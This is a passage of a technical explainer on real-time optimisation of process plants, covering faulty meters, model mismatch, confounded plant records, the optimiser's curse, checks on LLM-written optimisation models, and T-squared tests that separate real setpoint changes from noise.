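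In *Real-time optimization with persistent parameter adaptation applied to experimental rig*, Matias, Oliveira and colleagues tried three steady-state tests on a laboratory rig that uses water and air to imitate subsea oil wells. The three tests classified different parts of the same recording as steady, and the team chose a version of the $R$ test after looking at the plots. In a 16.5-minute run, the chosen test classified few periods as steady, so the optimiser seldom ran. It also triggered one optimisation between minutes 8 and 10, while conditions were still changing. That mistake hardly affected the fitted parameters, but Matias and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous in a plant.

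A model that follows the plant's dynamics does not have to wait for a steady state. When tested, it raised average liquid production by 4.9% over a fixed setting, compared with 3.9% for the version that waited. Plants that keep the waiting version can run its steady-state detector on old records with known changes and count how often it reports a steady state too early.

### Flow balances and faulty meters

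When the column is at steady state, as much material leaves it as enters. Suppose the true flows are 50 tonnes an hour of feed, 20 of product from the top and 30 of residue from the bottom, but the residue meter reads 31.5. The meters then show 50 tonnes an hour going in and 51.5 coming out.

Data reconciliation looks for the smallest adjustments that close the balance. With $x_i$ for the readings, $\hat{x}_i$ for the adjusted values and $\sigma_i$ for the typical random error of each meter, it solves

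$$\min \sum_i \frac{(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{x}_{\text{feed}} = \hat{x}_{\text{product}} + \hat{x}_{\text{residue}}$$

If the three meters are equally accurate, the software adjusts each reading by a third of the 1.5-tonne gap, to 50.5, 19.5 and 31.0. The balance now closes, but the software has changed the product flow from 20.0, which was correct, to 19.5.

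Suppose the optimiser recommends 0.4625 tonnes of steam per tonne of product, which is 9.25 tonnes an hour at the true flow. If the product flow is taken to be 19.5 tonnes an hour, the recommendation falls to 9.02 tonnes of steam an hour. Even if the model's slope of 0.20 were right, the impurity would then be almost 0.50% instead of 0.45%. Bias in one meter, on a flow that the steam calculation does not use directly, would remove nearly all the margin below the customers' limit.

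The engineer should therefore test the size of the gap before spreading it over the meters. If each meter has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 tonnes, the standard deviation of the gap is $0.3\sqrt{3} \approx 0.52$ tonnes. A gap of 1.5 tonnes is then 2.9 standard deviations. Random errors alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, so one of the meters is probably faulty.

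The total balance cannot show which meter is wrong, because a feed meter that reads 1.5 tonnes too low or a product meter that reads 1.5 tonnes too high would leave the same gap. A balance on one component can help identify the faulty meter. Suppose the lighter component makes up 40.48% of the feed, 99.70% of the product and 1.00% of the residue. With the readings above, 20.24 tonnes of it enter and 20.26 leave, so this balance almost closes. The gap would be about 1.5 tonnes if the product meter were at fault and about 0.6 if the feed meter were. The residue meter is therefore probably the faulty one, and the engineer can calculate the residue flow from the other two readings until the meter is repaired.

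Some faults pass these tests. Errors in two meters can cancel. A frozen sensor can agree with the balance for hours if the plant is steady, though the lack of normal scatter in its readings reveals the fault. An impurity analyser that reads 0.05 points too low changes the component balance by only 0.01 tonnes an hour, far below the noise. But that error is as large as the column's entire margin, so the plant needs regular laboratory samples to check the analyser.

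### Plant-model mismatch

Good data cannot make up for wrong equations in the process model. Pannocchia (2021) demonstrates this with a simulated reactor in *Steady-State Real-Time Optimization*, a lecture for doctoral students. In the simulated plant, two raw materials form an intermediate, which then reacts further into the product, a by-product and waste. The process model leaves out the intermediate and has two reactions instead of three. The optimiser correctly finds the feed flow and temperature that are best according to the model, but because of the mismatch, these settings give the plant a profit of 151.3, which is 22% below the 193.2 at its true optimum.

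According to Pannocchia, the model's optimum coincides with the plant's only if the model predicts both the right output and the right slope at that point. The slope is how much the output changes when a setpoint changes. Correcting the output alone is easy, because the software only has to add the difference between the last measurement and the last prediction to all later predictions.

On the column, this simple correction goes wrong in an instructive way. The model's slope is 0.20 and the true one is 0.40, so the first recommendation of 9.25 tonnes leads to an impurity of 0.60% instead of 0.45%. The software adds the missing 0.15 to the model and recalculates, which sends the steam back to 10.0. There the impurity is 0.30% again, the correction disappears, and the next recommendation is 9.25. The recommendations never settle. Many systems apply only part of each calculated move, and on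 the rig of Matias and colleagues the share was 40%. This rule would have helped the column too:

| Calculation | Steam, full moves | Impurity | Steam, 40% moves | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.00 | 0.30% | 10.00 | 0.30% |
| 1 | 9.25 | 0.60% | 9.70 | 0.42% |
| 2 | 10.00 | 0.30% | 9.64 | 0.44% |
| 3 | 9.25 | 0.60% | 9.63 | 0.45% |

With 40% moves, the steam approaches the true optimum of 9.625 tonnes without breaking the limit, even though the model's slope is still wrong. This works because the column's optimum lies at a limit, where measuring the output is enough. The reactor's optimum depends on the slopes, because it lies where one more degree or one more litre of feed brings no further gain. Modifier adaptation therefore measures the plant's slopes and corrects the model's slopes as well as its outputs. According to Pannocchia, it reaches the true optimum if the slope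 estimates are accurate, but obtaining them may not be simple, and the plant has to settle after every step.

### Cause and effect in records from a controlled plant

The column's slope of 0.20 came from records in which operators added steam whenever a difficult feed arrived. Automatic control creates the same problem in a purer form, since a controller responds to every disturbance by rule. Let $d$ be the extra impurity, in percentage points, that a difficult feed would cause at constant steam. The true impurity is

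$$y = 0.30 + d - 0.40\,(S - 10)$$

Suppose the controller adds $K$ tonnes of steam for each point of $d$, so that $S = 10 + Kd$. Substituting $d = (S-10)/K$ gives

$$y = 0.30 + \left(\frac{1}{K} - 0.40\right)(S - 10)$$

A model trained on these records will learn the slope in the brackets. With $K = 2.5$, the controller cancels every disturbance, so the impurity stays constant and steam appears to have no effect. With $K = 2$, each extra tonne of steam appears to raise the impurity by 0.10 points, although it actually lowers the impurity by 0.40. If the records also contain steam changes made for unrelated reasons, the estimate falls between the apparent and true effects, as does the column's estimate of a 0.20-point reduction per tonne.

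The records reflect how the controller adjusts steam to the feed as well as how the column behaves, so neither more data of the same kind nor a better learning algorithm will help. Adding the feed's composition to the model helps only if the steam sometimes changed independently of it. The reliable remedy is to make such changes deliberately. An engineer might raise or lower the steam by 0.2 tonnes in random order, regardless of the feed, and let the column settle after each move. The faulty model predicts a change of 0.04 points for each move, but the actual change will be 0.08. The number of moves needed to distinguish the two depends on the noise, which the next section covers.

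Engineers who cannot run such a test can search the plant's records for natural ones, such as a cut in steam supply caused by a boiler fault. They should check that nothing else changed at the same time.

### Detecting extrapolation

A learned model's predictions are most doubtful where training data are sparse, and an optimiser may well choose settings there because it searches for improvements on past operation. The simplest safeguard compares each variable with its range in the training data, but this misses unusual combinations. Suppose steam averaged 10 tonnes an hour with a standard deviation of 0.5, and feed averaged 50 with a standard deviation of 2. Their correlation was 0.9 because operators used more steam for more feed. A recommendation of 9.25 tonnes of steam at a feed of 53 is only 1.5 standard deviations from average on each variable, even though low steam hardly ever occurred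 with high feed.

The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. For two variables with standardised values $z_1$ and $z_2$ and correlation $\rho$, its square is

$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

Low steam with high feed gives $D^2 = 45$, while the same steam with a low feed of 47 gives 2.4. If the training data are roughly normally distributed, 99% of them have a value below 9.2, so the software could withhold any recommendation with a higher value. When the data form several clusters, for example because the column makes two grades of product, a single average and correlation describe them poorly, and the distance to the nearest few training points is a better measure.

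Another check is to train several models on different samples of the records and measure how much their predictions differ. Large differences are a warning that the predictions may be unreliable, but agreement is only weak evidence that they are correct, because all of the models learned from the same controlled plant and can share the same wrong slope.

The choice of variables used to calculate the distance matters as much as the formula. For example, the records may contain hundreds of hours at 9.25 tonnes of steam, all with an easy feed. If the distance is calculated only from steam and feed flow, today's recommendation will appear close to past operation even though today's feed is difficult. Even with a complete set of variables, a small distance shows only that the plant has been in a similar state before, not what will happen when someone deliberately moves it there.

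### Physics-based, learned and hybrid models

Developers can build a process model from physical laws, train it on records, or combine the two in a hybrid model. In an interview with Asharq Al-Awsat, a vice-president of the automation company Emerson argues for hybrid models. He says pure physics models can be hard to tune to the changing details of a real unit, while purely learned ones may produce recommendations that break physical laws or fail in conditions missing from their training data. Emerson sells hybrid models, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison, but the examples above support most of it.

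| | Physics-based | Learned | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical mismatch | A missing or simplified mechanism, as in the reactor | Patterns that hold only under past operation | Either kind, and tuning can hide a missing mechanism |
| Records from a controlled plant | Distort the parameters fitted to them | Can distort any effect, including its direction | Distort the learned part |
| Outside the data | Mass and energy balances still hold, but fitted parameters may not | Little basis for a prediction | The physics limits the error, but the learned correction may be wrong |

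The reliability of a hybrid model therefore depends on which parts are fixed by physics and which are learned from data. If physics fixes the effect of steam on impurity and the data adjust only the general level, the controller's usual behaviour can do little harm. But if the learned part can also change that effect, the model can end up with the same slope of 0.20 as before. The Emerson executive himself says that plants need a fallback for when a model runs outside its calibrated range.

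The best-known recent claim for hybrid models concerns the refineries of the oil company Aramco. Emerson (2026) announced in April that its models had achieved "yield and quality prediction accuracy of up to 98.5%" in catalytic reformers, key units that turn low-octane naphtha into a high-octane component of petrol. Engineers calibrated physics-based simulations with plant data, ran thousands of cases, and used the results to build models for Aramco's refinery planning. But the announcement also lists 98.5% among the benefits that Aramco "aims to achieve".

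The executive at Emerson, the developer, told Asharq Al-Awsat that the figure is the highest level reached in specific units, not an average over all units or sites. It measures how closely predictions matched actual operation. According to the interview, the company's information includes no figure for any increase in yield or margin.

Neither account defines accuracy or compares it with a baseline. If 98.5% means an average error of 1.5% on a yield of 80%, the model is off by 1.2 percentage points on average. A forecast that repeats last month's yield might do as well in a steady month. High accuracy is also easy to reach on a quantity that varies little. The column's faulty model, for example, predicts a purity of 99.55% when the true value is 99.40%. Scored on purity instead of impurity, it is more than 99.8% accurate, even though the product cannot be sold.

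The claim also does not establish whether the models compare options well, which is what a planner needs. A model that overestimates the yield of two feed blends by the same 1.2 points will still rank them correctly, but a model with the same average accuracy whose errors differ between blends may rank the wrong one first. Aramco could test this by recording the yield change the model predicts for each change of plan and comparing it with the actual change.

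### The optimiser's curse

When an optimiser chooses the option with the best estimate, the result will on average fall short of that estimate, even if the model is unbiased. Suppose an AI system compares ten production schedules, each of which would really save €100 a day. Its estimates are right on average, with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of €20. The optimiser picks the schedule with the highest estimate, which will average €131 a day, but the plant will still save only €100.

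The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse. For $n$ equally good options whose errors have standard deviation $s$, the average overestimate of the apparent winner is

$$s \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ the probability of a value below $z$. The result is $0.56s$ for two options, $1.54s$ for ten, $2.51s$ for a hundred and $3.24s$ for a thousand. A wider search therefore exaggerates the promised gain more, though the effect grows slowly.

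In practice the curse is often weaker. If one option is far better than the rest, it will usually also look best, and its estimate will be about right. Errors that all options share do not affect the choice. When the errors of any two options have a correlation of 0.75, the overestimate for ten options falls by half, to $0.77s$. Neighbouring setpoints in the same model tend to have very similar errors, so choosing among a thousand of them produces a smaller overestimate than choosing among a thousand independent options.

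The optimiser's curse affects limits as well as savings. Among the setpoints that the model predicts will meet the impurity limit, the cheapest tend to be those whose impurity it underestimates. The plant will therefore exceed the limit more often than would be expected from the model's average error.

One remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what is typical for such options. If past schedules saved €100 on average with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the corrected estimate is

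$$100 + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(\text{estimate} - 100)$$

With $\tau = 10$ and $s = 20$, an estimated saving of €150 shrinks to €110. A second schedule with an estimate of €130 but an error of $s = 5$ shrinks to €124, so it is the better choice. When all options have the same $s$, shrinking corrects the estimates but leaves their order unchanged. The method depends on a reliable figure for the typical saving, which may not exist yet for a new system.

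The plant can also re-estimate the benefit of the chosen option using data or a model that played no part in choosing it. This estimate is free of the selection effect, so a company that wants to know what an optimiser is worth should report it instead of the original. It can reduce the effect by searching only among options that differ in meaningful ways, or by penalising options with uncertain estimates, although the penalty may make the plant miss some real improvements.

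### Proving that an answer is optimal

The optimiser is easier to verify than the model, because for many problems it can supply a proof with its answer. Suppose a plant makes $x$ tonnes an hour of one grade and $y$ of another, with profits of 3 and 2 per tonne. A dryer can handle 4 tonnes an hour in total, and a pump limits the first grade to 2. The problem is to maximise $3x + 2y$ subject to $x + y \le 4$, $x \le 2$ and $x, y \ge 0$.

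A solver returns $x = 2$, $y = 2$, worth 10. Both limits hold, as anyone can check by inserting the numbers. To prove that no better plan exists, the solver also returns a multiplier for each limit, here 2 for the dryer and 1 for the pump. Mathematicians call these the dual solution. Multiplying each limit by its number and adding the results gives

$$3x + 2y = 2(x+y) + 1\cdot x \le 2\cdot 4 + 1\cdot 2 = 10$$

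No permitted plan can be worth more than 10, and this plan is worth 10. The engineer has verified the answer with a line of arithmetic and does not have to trust the solver's code.

The proof that 10 is the best possible value applies only to the problem as written. If the dryer has fouled and can handle only 3.5 tonnes, the plan of 2 and 2 is impossible, and the best the plant can do is 2 and 1.5, worth 9.

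This kind of proof works for linear problems. Schedules usually involve whole numbers, such as the number of batches, and for these the solver reports a bound on the value any schedule could achieve. If the best schedule found is worth 98 and the bound is 100, a better one could gain at most 2. Optimality is harder to prove for process models with curved relationships, like the reactor's. The standard optimality conditions, which Pannocchia sets out, also use multipliers, but under the usual assumptions every local optimum satisfies them, so a solver can stop at one when a better solution exists elsewhere. Restarting the solver from several points is a useful check. If every run ends at the same answer, that is encouraging, but it does not prove that the answer is the best one.

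### Optimisation models written by language models

Engineers can now describe a planning problem in ordinary words and have a language model write the equations and the solver code. The solver's proof is as sound as before, but it is much less certain that the equations describe the right problem.

Error rates depend heavily on the language model and the problems. In *ORSMT*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 18,204 answers to 3,034 problems from six sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from 2024. Only 27.1% of the answers were correct. OptiMind, which builds expert guidance into its training and use, got 62.1% of the same problems right. Newer models may do better.

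Language models are much less accurate on industrial optimisation problems than on textbook exercises. In tests in *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the small model GPT-4.1 Nano solved 87.2% of a set of easy exercises but 47.6% of IndustryOR, a set based on industrial cases. SIRL, a model trained specially for such tasks in 2025, dropped from 98.1% to 45.2%. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) cites a similar fall, from roughly 85% to 38%, for another specially trained model from 2025.

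These percentages are less exact than they look. The IndustryOR results in *SemOPT* are consistent with a test set of 42 problems, which would mean that the system Zhou and colleagues propose (64.3%) solved only two more problems than its strongest rival (59.5%). The answer keys are also unreliable. Li and Hai report that one team had to review and correct the labels of IndustryOR and another benchmark before testing on them.

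Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* that letting language models run and revise their code improved average accuracy for all 11 Qwen models tested, in one case by 49 percentage points. But an error message appears only when the code fails. Zhou and colleagues report that three rounds of self-correction repaired 66.7% of the errors that stopped the code or made the problem unsolvable, but only 21.4% of those in which the code ran and solved the wrong problem. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, cites an extreme case in which DeepSeek-V3.2, on problems that combine several requirements, produced code with a feasible solution 91.1% of the time but a correct model only 0.5% of the time. In *NLData2Opt* (2026), where models had to derive the numbers from data files, more programs also ran than gave the right value.

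Comparing the answer with a known one can also miss errors. Suppose the code for the two-grade plant contains an unrequested limit, $y \le 2$. The solver still returns 2 tonnes of each grade, worth 10, so the code passes. If the profits later change to 2 and 3 per tonne, the best plan is to make 4 tonnes of the second grade, worth 12, but the code will still recommend 2 tonnes of each, worth 10. Benchmarks that compare only the final value cannot detect this error. *OR-Space* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) brings the tasks closer to practice by spreading the requirements over business documents and data files and asking models to revise existing code, but it still counts a program as correct if its value is within 1% of the reference.

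Zhang and colleagues check the equations against the code directly, using software that searches for a plan that one allows and the other forbids. For the extra limit it could return $x = 0$, $y = 3$, which shows an engineer what is wrong. If no such plan exists, and both versions rank the allowed plans in the same order, the two are equivalent. The method handles linear problems and gave a result within ten seconds for about 95% of the 3,034, but for only 4 of the 14 with a thousand or more constraints. Automatic repair raised the share of answers in which equations and code matched from 43.2% to 88.2%, but the share that were also correct rose only from 25.2% to 40.2%. After repair, more than half of the matching pairs were still wrong, because equations and code can match while both omit a requirement from the original description.

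In this comparison, a second language model was a poor judge of whether equations and code were equivalent. Zhang and colleagues tested Opt-Verifier, a system in which language models review the structure of a formulation. It caught 86.9% of the pairs that differed, but it also wrongly flagged 58.2% of the pairs they had proved equivalent.

Li and Hai's tests need no reference answer or reviewer. They change one number at a time and check that the result moves in the direction that number's role requires. If the dryer's capacity rises from 4 to 5, the best profit must not fall. If a cost-minimising plan has no orders to fill, it should normally cost nothing. The tests raised no false alarms on 326 correct models, while an older method that looks for a minimum change in the result wrongly flagged 54.9% of them. Li and Hai's tests detected 56.1% of the main kinds of error that they planted,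 using about 25 quick solver runs per model.

The tests avoid false alarms only if the role of each number is known, and a language model that has to extract the roles from the text makes mistakes. Li and Hai examined every flagged model that had still produced the right value, and traced only 23.2% of the flags to real structural defects. They also prove that the tests miss a limit that has no effect at any of the tested values, and that most of the tests miss a coefficient that is wrong by a constant factor. The column's 0.20 is an error of this second kind, because the impurity moves in the right direction but by half the right amount.

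A correct optimisation model can also be too slow to use. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Costly Models*, tested 11 language models on 561 tasks and compared their correct programs with an expert's. For every language model, most of these programs took longer to solve than the expert's. In one task, GPT-5.5's code needed about 236 times as much solver time for the same answer. A plant that recalculates its setpoints every hour should therefore time the optimisation model on its largest real problem.

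Unlike benchmark designers, an engineer at a plant can also test the constraints against last year's actual production plans. If a plan that the plant carried out without trouble violates a limit, that limit is too tight or does not belong there. For example, $y \le 2$ is violated on any day when the plant made 3 tonnes of the second grade. To find missing limits, the engineer runs the optimiser for a range of prices and orders, then asks the people who operate the dryer and the pump which of the resulting plans they could not carry out.

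## Telling a worthwhile change from measurement noise

Even an optimiser with a sound model will recommend changes that are not worth making, because its measurements contain random errors. Suppose the column's model now has the correct slope of 0.40, and the column already runs at its best steam flow, 9.625 tonnes an hour, with an impurity of 0.45%. By chance, the analyser reads 0.47%, so the optimiser recommends 0.05 tonnes more steam. If the plant makes this change, the true impurity falls to 0.43%. An hour later the analyser reads 0.42%, and the optimiser recommends 0.075 tonnes less. The steam has moved twice although nothing about the column or its feed has changed. (This section's figures for the column, and its other small examples, are invented.)

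Miletic and Marlin (1998), in *On-line Statistical Results Analysis in Real-Time Operations Optimization*, proposed a check between the optimiser and the controllers, called results analysis. A statistical test compares the optimiser's new setpoints with the current ones, and the plant keeps the current ones unless the difference is larger than noise would plausibly produce. In their case studies, the test rejected most changes caused by noise and accepted most meaningful ones, so plants could earn more by making fewer changes.

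Unnecessary changes can cost money even if each one is small. Ronholm and Marlin (2002) point out in *Move Moderation in Real-Time Optimization Systems* that large moves also upset the plant, so product quality may deviate from its target while the process settles.

### From measurement noise to a control limit

On the column, an error of one point in the measured impurity shifts the recommended steam flow by 1/0.40 = 2.5 tonnes. If the analyser's random error has a standard deviation of 0.02 points, the recommendation has a standard deviation of 0.02 × 2.5 = 0.05 tonnes. A recommended change of 0.20 tonnes is four standard deviations, so noise is unlikely to explain it.

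Cheng and Zafiriou (2002), in *Results Analysis for Iterative Feedback Steady-State Optimization*, give the formulas for several setpoints. They write $u$ for the setpoints and $y$ for the measurements. The covariance matrix $U$ describes the measurement noise. Its diagonal holds the variance of each measurement, and the other entries record how the errors vary together. Software can estimate $U$ from readings taken between optimisations. A small measurement error $e$ shifts the recommended setpoints by $(du/dy)\,e$, so their covariance is

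$$Q = \left(\frac{du}{dy}\right) U \left(\frac{du}{dy}\right)^T$$

For the column, this is $2.5 \times 0.02^2 \times 2.5 = 0.0025$, the square of 0.05. A conventional system fits the model's parameters to the measurements and then calculates setpoints from the parameters, so $du/dy$ is the product of two sensitivities.

Hotelling's T-squared statistic measures the size of the proposed change relative to this noise:

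$$T^2 = (u_{i+1} - u_i)^T\, Q^{-1}\, (u_{i+1} - u_i)$$

where $u_i$ are the current setpoints and $u_{i+1}$ the recommended ones. With a single setpoint, $T^2$ is the squared number of standard deviations, or 16 for the change of 0.20 tonnes. The formula has the same form as the squared Mahalanobis distance used to detect extrapolation, but $Q$ describes the scatter of the recommendations instead of the spread of the training data.

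The plant makes the change if $T^2$ exceeds an upper control limit,

$$\text{UCL} = \frac{m(N+1)(N-1)}{N(N-m)}\,F_\alpha(m, N-m)$$

where $m$ is the number of setpoints, $N$ the number of readings used to estimate $U$, and $F_\alpha$ a value from standard statistical tables. With two setpoints, 50 readings and a significance level of 1%, $F_\alpha$ is 5.06 and the limit is about 10.5. If the plant knew the noise exactly, the limit would be 9.2. With only ten readings it would be about 21, because the estimate of the noise would itself be so uncertain. At the 1% level, noise alone still triggers about one change in every 100 calculations, which is roughly one every four days for an optimiser that runs hourly.

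Take a reactor with two setpoints, a feed flow and a temperature. Suppose noise gives the recommended flow a standard deviation of 0.03 kg/s and the recommended temperature one of 0.4 °C, and that the two errors are independent. For a recommended change of 0.05 kg/s and 0.6 °C,

$$T^2 = \left(\frac{0.05}{0.03}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^2 \approx 5.0$$

This is below 10.5, so the plant keeps its current setpoints. A change of 0.10 kg/s and 1.0 °C gives about 17.4, so the plant implements it.

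The result for the smaller change depends on whether the noise in the two setpoints is independent. If noise usually pushed them in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.8, it would seldom raise both together, as this change does. The change's $T^2$ would then be 25, and it would pass. With a correlation of +0.8, its $T^2$ would be only 2.9.

A change that fails the test can still pass later. If the optimiser recommends the same small change on average over four calculations with independent noise, the average has a quarter of the variance of a single recommendation, so its $T^2$ is 20. Slow changes also pass eventually if the software compares each recommendation with the current setpoints, not with the previous recommendation. For example, if the best flow rises by 0.02 kg/s a day, it differs from the setpoint by 0.10 kg/s after five days, which is enough to pass on its own.

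### What the test did in a simulated reactor

Cheng and Zafiriou tried the test on a simulated reactor in which two raw materials react reversibly to form two products. At each step, the optimiser could change the flow of one raw material by at most 0.1 kg/s and the temperature by at most 1 °C. Its model had incorrect reaction rates, and its measurements of four concentrations had 1.2% noise. It used each new set of measurements to correct the direction in which it searched for more profit, without refitting the model.

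Without the test, the reactor approached its true optimum over the first 22 periods of steady operation, and then its setpoints kept fluctuating around the optimum in response to noise. With the test, the reactor still made the useful moves in those periods, but its setpoints then stayed constant. The test missed one real change, at period 14, when the model's error still needed correcting, but this did not affect the overall result.

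The simulation is good evidence that the test prevents needless moves, but weak evidence that it raises profit. Cheng and Zafiriou say that the fluctuations caused no significant loss of true profit in this case, though the moves might have had costs of their own. The measured profit fluctuated much more than the true profit, so an engineer who judged the optimiser by measured profit alone would have been misled.

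Their calculation also takes a shortcut that could matter in a plant. For convenience, they calculate the inverse of $Q$ directly as

$$Q^{-1} = \left(\frac{dy}{du}\right)^T U^{-1} \left(\frac{dy}{du}\right)$$

where $dy/du$ is the model's prediction of how the concentrations respond to the setpoints. Inserting this into the formula for $T^2$ shows that the test now compares the predicted change in the four concentrations with the noise in measuring them. On the column, this gives the same answer as before, because the optimum lies at the impurity limit and the optimiser simply inverts the model's slope. The two versions can differ when the optimum lies away from any limit. If profit is almost flat there, small measurement errors can move the recommendation a long way. The predicted change in concentrations will then look significant even though noise caused it. An engineer can check the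 shortcut by adding random errors to one set of measurements many times, rerunning the whole calculation and measuring the scatter of the recommended setpoints.

### Minimum-profit rules and move caps

According to Ronholm and Marlin, industrial practice at the time was simpler. Plants changed their setpoints only if the predicted increase in profit reached a minimum, and they limited how far each setpoint could move in one step.

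Noise also affects the predicted gain used in a minimum-profit rule. The optimiser picks the best point in its model, so it never predicts a loss from moving there. Suppose the reactor's profit falls with the square of the temperature's distance from its best value, by €10 an hour at 1 °C. If the temperature is already at its best value and noise shifts the recommendation by 0.4 °C, the model predicts a gain of $10 \times 0.4^2$ = €1.60 an hour, but the plant would lose €1.60 an hour. The minimum must therefore be well above the predicted gains that noise alone can produce, and calculating those requires much the same information as $Q$.

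A cap limits the damage from one bad recommendation but does not distinguish a real change from noise. With a cap of 0.03 tonnes, the column's steam would still rise and fall for no reason, only in smaller steps. Ronholm and Marlin add that restricting the search to a small region can send the plant in a poor initial direction. If profit barely changes near the current setpoints, a plant with both rules may also fail to follow a large shift in the optimum, because no permitted step has a large enough predicted profit gain.

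Caps can also interfere with the statistical test. If the reactor's cap were 0.05 kg/s and 0.6 °C, the largest permitted increase in both setpoints would have a $T^2$ of 5.0, so the test would block it however far the optimum had moved. Zhang et al. (2001), in *Results analysis for trust constrained real-time optimization*, found that such caps can seriously degrade the existing tests, and proposed testing the optimiser's multipliers as well as the setpoints. The multiplier on a cap indicates how much more profit the model predicts if the cap is relaxed slightly, so a multiplier well above its own noise suggests that the optimum lies beyond the cap.

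Ronholm and Marlin instead shorten the move after it has passed the test. A second optimisation balances the loss of predicted profit against the size of the move, while keeping the shortened move statistically significant. In simulations with sudden and gradual disturbances, biased sensors and impure feed, this greatly reduced the number of large moves, and profit rose or fell only very slightly. They recommend keeping both the test and the shortening step, with a somewhat higher control limit.

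### Limits and poorly determined parameters

Limits on the setpoints themselves are harder to handle, because they change the shape of the noise distribution. Suppose the reactor temperature may not exceed 90 °C, and without that limit the recommendation would scatter around 90.2 °C with a standard deviation of 0.4 °C. The optimiser will recommend exactly 90 °C about seven times in ten and something lower otherwise, and a single covariance matrix describes this distribution badly.

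Yip and Marlin therefore calculate the region in which the optimum would probably lie if there were no limits, then move every point outside the limits to the most profitable permitted point. Most results from 500 full optimisations with randomly varied parameters fell inside the resulting region. Their test also treats the previous optimum as uncertain, because it was also calculated from noisy data. The test enlarges the regions around the old and new optima until they just touch, and the plant makes the change only if the confidence level at which they touch exceeds a chosen threshold.

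This level is $1 - e^{-T^2/8}$ for two setpoints when they are away from any limit and both results have equal noise. In the reactor example, it is 47% for the smaller change and 89% for the larger one. A threshold of 50% would therefore give the same two decisions as the original test, although the corresponding limit on $T^2$, about 5.5, is much lower.

Noise can also enter through the model's parameters. If the available measurements barely distinguish two parameters, the estimates are ill-conditioned, so small errors in the data cause large errors in the estimates. For example, the data might determine the sum of two reaction rates to within 0.01 but their difference only to within 1. The fitted model will still match the measurements closely, but the two estimated rates can shift in opposite directions from one calculation to the next and change the recommended setpoints. Miletic and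 Marlin (1998), in *Results diagnosis for real-time process operations optimization*, use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to find the combinations of parameters that the data determine poorly. A second hypothesis test, with its own control limit, can then keep such estimates from reaching the optimiser.

### Statistical significance and profit

A statistically significant change may be worth almost nothing. If the reactor's profit fell by only €0.10 an hour at 1 °C from the best temperature, a recommended change of 1.2 °C would be three standard deviations and would pass a test on temperature alone. But it would earn only about €0.14 an hour, probably less than the cost of disturbing the plant. A minimum-profit rule applied after the statistical test would reject the change.

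A test can also block a worthwhile change, which is a less obvious mistake. In the steeper case, where profit falls by €10 an hour at 1 °C from the best temperature, suppose the true distance is 0.8 °C. Moving to the recommended temperature would gain an average of $10 \times (0.8^2 - 0.4^2)$ = €4.80 an hour, even after allowing for noise in the recommendation. But 0.8 °C is only two standard deviations, so a test at the 1% level would allow the change only about one time in four. The plant would usually make the change after a few more calculations, so the loss comes from the delay. For an optimiser that runs once a day, or a plant whose optimum moves often, the delay could cost more than the needless moves that the test prevents.

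Yip and Marlin's simulation shows both sides of this trade-off. They ran 100 optimisations of a reactor and raised one reaction rate by 50% halfway through. Total profit was $106,570 without a test, $106,670 with a threshold of 50%, and $106,370 with a threshold of 70%. The 70% threshold, which did worse than no test, corresponds to a $T^2$ cutoff of about 9.6 away from the limits, close to the 10.5 in Cheng and Zafiriou's case. The differences are below 0.3% and come from one simulated disturbance, so they do not show which threshold is best in general. They suggest that a plant should choose its threshold by simulating its own disturbances instead of adopting the conventional 1%.

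Zyngier (2006), in *Monitoring, Diagnosing and Enhancing the Performance of Linear Closed-Loop Real-Time Optimization Systems*, measures uncertainty in money. Her "profit gap" is the range between the highest and lowest profit that the plant could earn under the optimiser, given the uncertainty in the optimiser's model. If the gap is substantial, her method designs plant experiments to narrow it, choosing those with the highest total profit during and after the experiment. The method applies to linear models and, like the other tests, assumes that the model has the right structure.

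### Wrong models and learned models

The control limit accounts for noise but not for an incorrect model. Ronholm and Marlin simulated a plant with three reactions and an optimiser whose model had only two. Profit was far below the optimum with the statistical test in place and improved greatly when they removed it. They wrote that the test had left the plant "stuck" at a poor operating point. They advise relaxing the control limit or removing the test in such cases.

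This can happen in the column with the faulty slope of 0.20. With 40% moves, the first step takes the steam from 10.00 to 9.70 tonnes. The model then recommends 9.55, a further cut of 0.15. Because the model's slope is too small, the same analyser noise gives the recommendation a standard deviation of 0.10 tonnes instead of 0.05, so $T^2$ is only 2.25. The test blocks the change, and the column stays at 9.70. Without the test it approached 9.625, so the blocked change costs about €2.25 an hour in steam.

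Forbes, Marlin and MacGregor, in *Model adequacy requirements for optimizing plant operations*, describe how to check beforehand whether a model can have its optimum at the same point as the real process. If it cannot, the optimiser will recommend the wrong setpoints, and a precise estimate of $Q$ will show only how consistently it does so.

Learned models make $Q$ harder to estimate. Rerunning the optimiser with simulated measurement noise, as above, leaves out the uncertainty from training. To include it, an engineer has to retrain the model on different samples of the records and optimise each version. The spread of the models' predictions is not an adequate substitute for the spread of their optima. Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026), in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, trained a hybrid model and a purely learned one on a simulated chemical process. Both matched the measurements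 closely, and their predictions varied little when training started from different random values. Yet their optima differed substantially from the true one. In the worst cases, operating at these optima lost close to 30% of the profit with the hybrid model and more than 50% with the learned model.

The trained models also had many false optima, whereas the real process had only one optimum. This undermines the test in another way, because a tiny measurement error can make the optimiser jump from one false optimum to another. If the recommended temperature jumps by 6 °C, and $Q$ reflects only the 0.4 °C scatter around each optimum, $T^2$ is 225 and the change passes easily, although nothing in the plant has changed. Restarting the optimiser from several points, as described for curved models, helps to reveal this problem before the plant relies on the test.

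There seems to be no published application of the T-squared test to a machine-learned optimiser. Recent work uses related checks at other points:

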